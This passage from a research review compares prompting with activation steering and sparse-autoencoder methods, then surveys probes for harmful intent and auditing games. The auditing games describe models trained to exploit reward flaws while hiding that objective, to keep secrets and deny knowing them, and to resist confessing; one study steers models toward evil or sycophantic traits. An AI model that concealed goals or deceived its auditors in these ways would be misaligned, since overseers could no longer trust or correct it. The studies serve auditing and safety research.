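GPT-4o-mini is also the judge. Wu and colleagues ask it for separate scores for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), because a judge that had to give a single rating tended to ignore a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or 0 if any of them is 0:

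$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

In one example, the concept is positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction is to explain natural selection. The prompted model's answer compared nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for a score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The answer from a model steered with an SAE feature called natural selection "a resounding success" and then praised the attendees. It got 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for a score of 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

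### Prompting wins at steering but not at detection

The table gives the main averages over the four places. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to its activations instead of its weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive answers more likely. The "trained steering vector" is trained only to make those answers more likely.

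| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | |
| LoRA | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |
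| Word counts | | 0.914 |

The best method depends on the task. Difference-in-means has the highest detection score, in a statistical tie with the linear probe and ReFT-r1, but its steering score is only about a quarter of prompting's. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering.

The two SAE rows also show, within one technique, that a feature that detects a concept better does not necessarily steer better. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the feature that best detects each concept, rather than picking features by their labels, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly. Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection therefore came from the label-based selection.

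The word-count baseline is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, and it reads no activations at all. It still came within 0.03 of the best detector. The test texts even included decoys that use a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical quirks of machine-written text, so a high AUROC here is weak evidence that a detector has found anything deep. (The "prompt" in the detection column is GPT-4o-mini reading the text and rating it, not a prompted Gemma.)

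Prompting's lead in steering also depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT were nearly tied, scoring 0.698 and 0.701 on one set of concepts and 0.731 and 0.722 on the other. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07 while LoReFT reached 0.77, and ReFT-r1 scored slightly lower than it had on the 2B model. The larger model probably follows instructions better, which directly helps prompting.

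### What the lowest scores can show

AxBench's main and appendix tables include no results for an unsteered model or a random vector. This matters little for the gap between prompting and the other methods, but it makes the lowest scores in the steering table hard to interpret, because an unsteered model would not score zero.

Some of the concepts, such as phrases in which somebody says something, are so common that they appear even without steering. Suppose the unsteered model always answers fluently and to the point, and 5% of its answers touch on the concept weakly. Each of those answers scores 1.5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.075. The linear probe's 0.098 might therefore reflect a small effect or none, and the order of the methods that score near 0.1 means very little.

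In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add the missing comparisons. They tested 23 methods on AxBench-style concepts, measured every change against the unsteered model, and included a difference-in-means vector with shuffled labels as a control. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, they list only the methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1 on English prompts. The list includes difference-in-means but not SAEs or linear probes, which implies that SAEs and linear probes gained less than 0.1.

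A low score can also understate how well a method works, as the trained steering vector shows. In AxBench, at layer 20, it scored 0.001 on the small model and 0.024 on the large one, probably worse than no steering. *Steer Like the LLM* describes essentially the same kind of vector, also added to every token at layer 20 and trained to make the example answers more likely. It scored 0.504 and 0.633. Something in AxBench's set-up evidently made the method fail, and Wu and colleagues say they found it hard to use.

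### Choosing better SAE features

AxBench scores an SAE feature on whether it produces what its label describes, so a useful feature with a wrong label fails. The other methods don't have this problem, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of SAEs' weak result. But they took every concept from an SAE's own list, which guaranteed that some feature was supposed to match it, an advantage few real users would have.

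Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, trace the problem to how people label features. A label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, but steering depends on how the feature affects the model's output, and the two often differ. They give each feature an output score, which measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the words associated with it. Discarding features with low scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold.

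That gain is large, but it starts from a low score. Tripling AxBench's 0.165 gives about 0.5, still well below prompting. Unless another feature can replace each one dropped, discarding features also removes from the test the concepts that SAEs handle worst. A fair comparison must either test prompting on the same reduced list of concepts or score the SAE zero on every concept for which it has no usable feature.

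Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect in steering. Xie listed the features most active at the end of prompts that contained a formatting rule, then removed any that were just as prominent without the rule. For writing in lowercase, this left two features whose labels had no obvious connection with lowercase, yet steering Gemma-2-9B with either one made 91% or 92% of its answers comply. For writing in JSON, it left three features with labels about JSON, but steering with them made only 44%, 26% and 0% of answers comply. Difference-in-means vectors did better on both rules, with 96% compliance for lowercase and 98% for JSON.

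In the lowercase test, steering also beat a direct instruction, which achieved 80%. This was a single run with one wording of the instruction, but it shows that prompting does not always outperform steering.

### The relabelled features of Jørgensen and Hansen

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels altogether with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. They ran posts from eleven of the site's forums, such as those on cooking, law and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and recorded which SAE features were active. They treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag if the feature is active on enough of a post's tokens, and matched features with the tags they predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

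In several cases, steering with these pairs matched AxBench's score for LoRA, which was far above the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, but it still scored below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it appears because LoRA was not rerun on the new concepts. Its score comes from AxBench, where it was tested on descriptions such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". The relabelled SAE features had to produce concepts such as "dinosaur" or "alcohol". These are easier to work into an answer and for a judge to recognise, so LoRA might well have scored higher on them too.

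Prompting gives a rough check on this, since Jørgensen and Hansen did run it on both kinds of concept with the same procedure. The prompting score also rose with the new labels, which they attribute to the model understanding simpler labels better. Some of the SAEs' improvement must have the same cause.

LoRA's score in AxBench was also easy to beat. On Gemma-2-9B it was about 0.59, lower than on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, while LoReFT reached 0.77. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's concepts and judge, compared with 0.641 at layer 20 in AxBench. The 2026 test used shorter answers and different instructions, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that LoRA's score depends heavily on how a team sets it up.

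Even so, the new labels did more than make the test easier. On the concept score alone, the relabelled features scored close to prompting, while random features with their original labels had scored far below it. Easier concepts would have helped both methods, so they might not have closed the gap. In a separate test with the original labels, the selected features also steered better than random ones. The output score contributed modestly, so most of the benefit came from matching features with tags.

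If SAE steering now nearly matches prompting on the concept score but not overall, most of the remaining gap must be in relevance and fluency. For example, when asked how to say "good evening" in French with its "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave full marks for the concept and for relevance but only 1 for fluency. Other answers were worse. When asked for the history of Walt Disney with an ornithology feature turned up, the model told the life story of a bird. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

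Their result also depends on favourable selection. They tested prompting and SAEs on the pairs for which the SAE's match was best, and prompting still came out ahead. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, they failed to steer the model well. They chose a separate strength for each feature, using twenty answers. They say that AxBench used one strength throughout, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept, using five answers.

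Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge made mistakes. It gave a feature for Spain a concept score of 0 when the model wrote its code comments in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

### Teaching a steering vector to imitate a prompt

Like a steering vector, a prompt changes a model's activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* measures that change. The researchers first have a model write an answer under a steering prompt, then run the same answer through the model without the prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect at each token.

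The push from a prompt varies widely between tokens, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. With a prompt for sycophancy, the push is strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens.

The proposed method, *Prompt Steering Replacement*, therefore adds a gate:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

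As before, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the overall strength. The list $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned, and they determine from the activations $h$ how strongly to steer at each token. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.8, the model is steered at 0.8 times the full strength, and if it is negative, the model isn't steered at all. The researchers train all of this to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused. They can also discard answers in which the prompt failed, so the method learns only from the prompt's successes and may outperform it.

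On AxBench, the version that steers every layer beat prompting on both models:

| Method, at layer 20 unless stated | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, no gate | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained vector with gate | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, no gate | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, with gate | 0.871 | 1.120 |

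Most of the improvement over difference-in-means comes from training the vector and steering all layers, not from the gate. On the larger model, training a single vector to imitate the activations raises the score from 0.322 to 0.903, and steering all layers raises it to 1.053. Adding the gate raises it by another 0.067. When only one layer is steered, the gate adds almost nothing on this model.

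The lead over prompting is also less secure than it looks. The researchers copied the prompting scores from AxBench instead of running the prompts again, and the lead on the larger model is only 0.045. They tried several versions of their method, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. On the smaller model, the gain came with a noticeable drop in relevance. A stronger model than Gemma wrote the training answers for AxBench, and prompting had no such help beyond the text of the prompt.

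A second test, closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, measured how well the method could make three models behave in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating way. The researchers compared it with prompting at equal coherence, so that a method could not score higher by making the answers less coherent. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gated version at all layers scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 on the three models, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Difference-in-means at one layer scored no more than 35 on any of them. So a well-trained steering method can instil a bad trait at least as well as an instruction can. The test did not measure how well the method removes such traits, which is what developers usually want to do.

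The method did worse on formatting instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check compliance. The version that won on AxBench complied less often than prompting on all four models, and by a wide margin on Gemma-2-9B (71%, against 86% for prompting). Another version, trained to make the prompted answers more likely, beat prompting on one model. The method did worse partly because some instructions contain a number, such as "Ensure that your response is in 3 sections", and a single vector cannot specify the number. On the remaining instructions, the second version beat prompting on three of the four models.

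Adding a gated steering vector at one layer while keeping the written instruction raised compliance from 86% to 93% on Gemma-2-9B and from 73% to 90% on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, but slightly reduced coherence. The steering method used training examples and the prompt did not, so a prompt that included a few of those examples would have been a fairer baseline.

### Side effects and practical tasks

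AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues added nine other measures, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They found that, on both Gemma models, every steering method with a stronger effect than their prompt also did more damage on average. The gated method from *Steer Like the LLM* again produced more of the concept than the prompt did, but at its best setting it worsened the eleven measures by an average of 11 or 12% of their range.

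Their results for English prompts on Gemma-2-2B show the trade-off a user would face. All three columns give the change from the unsteered model, on scores that range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
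| Gated steering at all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

The two prompts show why the strength of a baseline matters. LoRA looks clearly better than the template, because it adds more of the concept and reduces relevance by the same amount, so a team that had tried only the template would have recommended LoRA. But compared with the prompt that a language model wrote for each concept, LoRA adds only slightly more of the concept and reduces relevance by almost three times as much.

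Yang and colleagues weight all eleven measures equally, which is a convenient choice, and some steering methods beat the prompt on particular measures. Despite their finding, someone who needs a concept to come through very strongly and doesn't mind some damage may still prefer the gated method to prompting.

They also switched the instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The prompt kept all of its overall gain, gated steering kept 92%, and difference-in-means kept only 46%. The steered models usually still produced the concept in the new languages, but relevance and fluency declined more.

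Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, moved further from AxBench, to formatting rules, tool use, mathematics and safety judgments. They compared an unsteered model, an instruction and several steering methods on three models. The newest is Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Task, Qwen3-8B | Unsteered | Prompt | Best of five steering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a formatting rule | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
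| Complete a tool request after a follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Complete a longer tool conversation | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Solve MATH500 problems | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Judge whether an action is safe | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

Prompting does much better than steering on formatting, on the other two models as well. One of the five rules was to end with the sentence "Hope this helps!", and no steering method produced this ending even once on any model. Steering did best on the rule to write in lowercase, which fits Xie's result. A constant push may be better suited to a property that every word can have than to an exact sentence that must appear in only one place.

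The tasks on which steering beat prompting are weak evidence for steering. In the 600 tool conversations, steering succeeded 63 times (10.5%) and prompting 57 times (9.5%), and the steering figure is the best of five methods. In the safety test, the model had to call an action safe or unsafe, so always giving the more common answer would have been right at least half the time. Neither prompting nor steering reached 50% on Qwen3-8B, so steering's lead of 1.4 points is no reason to use either.

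On mathematics, the prompt made Qwen3-8B perform slightly worse than it did without steering or the prompt. The same happened with Gemma-2-9B, but not with Llama-3.1-8B. Telling a model to reason well may add little when its developers have already trained it to do so. The best of the five steering methods, again the one used for comparison, solved about 8 more problems out of 280 than the unsteered Qwen3-8B, which is a small gain. None of the five improved Qwen3-8B's score on AMC 2023, a different set of competition problems.

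Prompting Qwen3-8B to shorten its reasoning reduced token use by 42%, while steering reduced it by at most 3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one steering method reduced token use by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The prompt reduced token use by 30% and left accuracy at 47%.

All of these comparisons use models of about 9 billion parameters or fewer, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. AxBench gives some reason to expect prompting to improve with scale, since prompting's score rose by half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger. But the gated method's score rose too, and two sizes of one model family are too few to show whether the gap between the methods would widen or close.

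### Whether prompting is an unfair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting benefits from the models' training in following instructions. That training probably explains much of prompting's lead, but someone choosing a method for practical use has no reason to discount that lead because of it.

In other respects AxBench favoured steering. The steering methods could use the model's activations and choose from 14 steering strengths, and most had 144 examples per concept, while prompting got one untested prompt. Prompting might have led by more if it had been given the same examples or a choice of 14 wordings.

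The objection is stronger when the question is scientific, such as whether an SAE feature represents the concept on its label. If the feature steers the model less well than a prompt does, that is hardly evidence against the label. The prompt contains the same description that the judge uses to score the answer, while the SAE has only a fixed direction that someone else labelled. For this question, random directions and directions found by other methods are better comparisons.

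SAEs also lost to difference-in-means in AxBench, scoring 0.165 to its 0.239. Instruction training gives difference-in-means no advantage over SAEs. Difference-in-means did have labelled examples, but using the same examples to choose SAE features did not raise the SAEs' score. Jørgensen and Hansen's features might do better against difference-in-means, but the researchers did not run that method on their new concepts.

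Steering methods can also benefit from instruction training. The gated method learned from answers that a model wrote when given instructions, and it improved on earlier methods largely by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. A model that follows instructions better should provide better answers to imitate.

Researchers could measure prompting's advantage by repeating AxBench on *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. If the ranking of the methods reversed, instruction training would probably explain prompting's lead. That would be useful to know about steering, but it would matter little to anyone running a chatbot, since nearly all chatbots have had this training.

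## Detecting concepts and hidden behaviour: probes and plain questions against elaborate tools

AxBench was an easy test for detectors, since counting words did almost as well as the best detector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set harder tests, hoping that SAEs would win. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's features against one. But if the features do capture those concepts, they should make some practical task easier, such as training a probe on poor data.

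The researchers collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an athlete is a basketball player, whether an address is in Manhattan, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

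The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours (which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts), boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings of each.

An *SAE probe* adds a step. The SAE first turns the activations into features, and the researchers keep the $k$ features whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then fit a logistic regression to those features alone. They used 16 or 128 features, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million. A classifier restricted to 16 meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidents of the training data than one that weighs thousands of activations, and this advantage should matter most under difficult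 conditions. They tested four:

| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Little data | Trained on as few as 2 examples, and at most 1,024 |
| Imbalance | Made "yes" examples anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data |
| Label noise | Flipped up to half of the training labels |
| Shifted inputs | Tested on translated, altered or unusually hard texts, for 8 of the datasets |

### The quiver of arrows

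To avoid rewarding SAE probes for lucky test scores, Kantamneni and colleagues use a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods a practitioner already has, and the SAE probes are new arrows. For each dataset, the researchers

1. score every baseline on validation data, which they keep apart from the test data;
2. pick the baseline with the highest validation score and record its test score;
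3. add the SAE probes to the set, and pick again by validation score;
4. subtract the old test score from the new one.

In symbols, let $V(m)$ and $T(m)$ be the validation and test scores of method $m$, let $B$ be the set of baselines, and let $S$ be the set of SAE probes. The value of adding the SAE probes is

$$\Delta = T\Big(\underset{m \in B \cup S}{\arg\max}\; V(m)\Big) - T\Big(\underset{m \in B}{\arg\max}\; V(m)\Big)$$

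Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with an AUROC of 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner who picks between them by validation score will choose the SAE probe and get a test AUROC 0.02 lower than with logistic regression. Picking by test score would hide this loss. Adding a method can never lower the best test score, so any new method would look harmless at worst, and most would look slightly useful.

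With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The choice stayed the same on the other 99, so the whole decline came from those 14.

This was not very surprising, since a helpful restriction adds little when the data are good. Under the harder conditions of scarce data or unbalanced classes, the procedure picked SAEs on up to 40 datasets, but they still brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. Under two other hard conditions, label noise and shifted inputs, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so choosing by validation score makes little sense. The researchers therefore compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe, and logistic regression did better on average.

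One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", with training data in English and test data in French. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English words and did not activate on the French translation. A language model had labelled the feature "mentions of living rooms", which gives no indication that it misses the French phrase.

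To test whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on two shifted datasets by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

### Advantages that shrank against better baselines

Another possible advantage of SAEs is that people can interpret their features. Kantamneni and colleagues found several uses for this, but then found that simpler methods could achieve most of the same results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results "initially tricked" them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

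One dataset asks whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature got an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to discover a flaw in the data, which was that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also have found this flaw with logistic regression, because that classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

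In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature seemed to respond to bad grammar. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the official labels really were ungrammatical. Three language models, voting on 1,000 sentences, classified 25% of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression also flagged bad labels, but the single feature was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, even though the researchers had trained both on the faulty labels.

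This is a limited point in the feature's favour. All the classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the feature must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. The feature would be more useful for finding suspicious labels than for judging grammar.

The clearest example of a baseline problem concerns texts whose evidence is spread over many tokens. An Anthropic team had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used the highest value of each feature or activation anywhere in the text. Taking the maximum suits SAE features, which are mostly zero, but it works poorly on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

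$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The learned list $v$ measures the evidence at each token, and $q$ determines the weights $a_t$, which add up to 1.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
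| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

A team that stopped at the middle row would have reported that SAEs help on a fifth of datasets. This comparison used at most 60 datasets, so the final 8.7% represents about five wins at most.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) has since used all 113 of the study's datasets as a benchmark for new designs.

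SAEs can still be useful for inspecting data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that finding flaws was considerably easier in practice with SAEs, because public websites already list the features with their labels and example texts.

### DeepMind's test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and tried them on a job that safety teams care about. In a post from March 2025 on negative results for SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise users with harmful intentions. (Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the 113 datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

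A useful detector has to work on attacks its developers have not seen. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, and tested on 3,850 from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request and asks only how many words it contains.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had learned from general text, so the team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

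Part of the problem is that an SAE's copy of the activations omits some information. The team found that linear probes trained on the copies had a lower AUROC than probes trained on the originals, by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. At an AUROC of 0.999, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs. A drop of 0.048 raises that to about 1 in 20.

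SAEs did help prepare this experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAEs, but they probably improved its score, because a probe trained on the original data might have relied on question marks.

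The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Besides this experiment, the decision rested on other groups' results. SAEs had done worse than simple methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks.

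Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the discussion of the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better, because restricting a probe to a few concepts helps only if harmful intent is a simple combination of them. Nanda answered that a small gap would not have worried him, but that one this large meant either that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept or that the model had no such concept. Smith and colleagues concede that they became less sure what even an ideal SAE should achieve here. The result is therefore a good reason to use linear probes to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence that SAE features are wrong.

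*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems, and was measuring its progress on practical test tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". DeepMind did not abandon the older tools altogether, and released a new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, that same month.

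### Later results for and against SAEs

The best case for SAE probes comes from a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and used real ones only for testing. SAE probes transferred to the real messages better than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

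Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The change from invented to real data may have been larger, many messages were in Japanese, and the detector had to label each token instead of a whole text. With English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage on the invented messages. The comparison between probes also leaves out a stronger baseline, a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. It found as many items exactly as the SAE probes did, and more items at least in part.

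In the same project, Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick out the personal details, and it scored 51% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal details found with the share of flagged items that are correct. An SAE probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. The probe had training examples and the question did not, so the gap doesn't show how well a tuned prompt would have done. Much larger models did about as well as the probe when asked directly, but cost far more to run.

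SAEs may also help when there are no labels for what is being detected. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses only safe examples and flags anything unusual. Switching one such detector from raw activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. That is a substantial gain, but a developer who can collect even a few hundred unsafe examples should try a linear probe first.

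*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, so a poor score can't be explained by the possibility that a human label such as "harmful intent" may not match any concept in the model. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the true features, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974. The logistic regression had labels for every feature, and its average covers only the 4,096 most common ones, but the SAE evidently missed information that was present in the activations.

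*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies artificial data with more concepts than dimensions, so concepts must share activations. In this setting, linear probes can fail on combinations of concepts absent from their training data, even when they can detect each concept separately. SAEs also fail, but an older, slower method that solves for the active concepts afresh for each input succeeds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) finds that SAE features for detecting malicious prompts are also susceptible to dataset-specific shortcuts. Readable features make these shortcuts easier to notice, but only if someone inspects the features.

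### Finding what nobody has specified

In all the tests that SAEs lost, the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that this explains the mixed record. An SAE lists candidate concepts without anyone having to specify them, so it can help answer open questions, such as what makes people click on a headline.

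The argument is sensible, but it still requires a baseline, though a different one. A language model can also read many texts and suggest what they have in common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that SAEs found bigger differences between models' answers, at lower cost, than two methods that relied on a language model alone. After Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method, it performed about as well as SAEs.

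Kempf and colleagues generated suggestions from 1,000 real user prompts and checked them on 500 others. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The language-model method described the tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, only the language-model method detected that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

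Both methods failed on the model that secretly assumed its user was female. That model came from a different kind of test, in which the auditor knows there is something to find.

### Auditing games and secret knowledge

In an *auditing game*, one group trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and another group tries to discover what it is. Investigators may use *black-box* tools, which use only the model's input and output text, or *white-box* tools, which read or change the model's activations.

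Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is often cited in favour of elaborate tools. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. This is good evidence that an audit can succeed, but the teams could combine tools, so it doesn't show which tool was needed. Marks, who helped run the game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good baseline for the SAE-based approach. The training data were easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realised.

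Human teams are also scarce, and cannot play again once they know the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced them with small language models and tested many tools on three kinds of secret:

- A model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- A model follows an instruction that reaches it in encoded form, and refuses to reveal the instruction.
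- A model answers as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

Given the kind of secret to look for, the auditor guesses the secret from one exchange with the model and the output of one tool. When the secret is the user's gender, the auditor gets one guess between two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The white-box tools showed the auditor either SAE features or words that the model's middle layers seemed to favour. As a placebo, Cywiński and colleagues took the same kind of readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret. Readings from the secret-keeping model helped the auditor in most settings when the questions were ordinary. The placebo readings generally did nothing or made the guesses worse, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the tools were picking up the secret, not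 just giving the auditor more text to think about.

White-box tools lost to simpler black-box methods when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The best black-box methods start the model's answer for it, or have it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy has less effect. With these methods, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. All the methods did poorly on the secret word in this test. White-box tools helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

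An earlier draft had been more favourable to the white-box tools. The researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it whatever the topic. When they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the tools became less effective on the secret-word model, so the way researchers plant a secret can make it easier to detect.

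The gender result shows that text alone was enough for an auditor who knew to ask about gender. The methods that Kempf and colleagues compared may therefore have missed the assumption as much because they lacked the right question as because they lacked access to the model's internals.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real audit in *AuditBench*. Their investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, can hold long conversations and is not told what kind of behaviour to expect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

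The researchers made four models for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in total. Two of the four learned from demonstrations, conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two learned from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. One model of each pair learned only from examples of good concealment, while the other also learned from confessions marked as mistakes, which made it more secretive.

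The investigator always has ordinary chat and, in most conditions, one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour. With 16 runs for each model, every success rate is based on 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's answers, writing as the user, or continuing raw text, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
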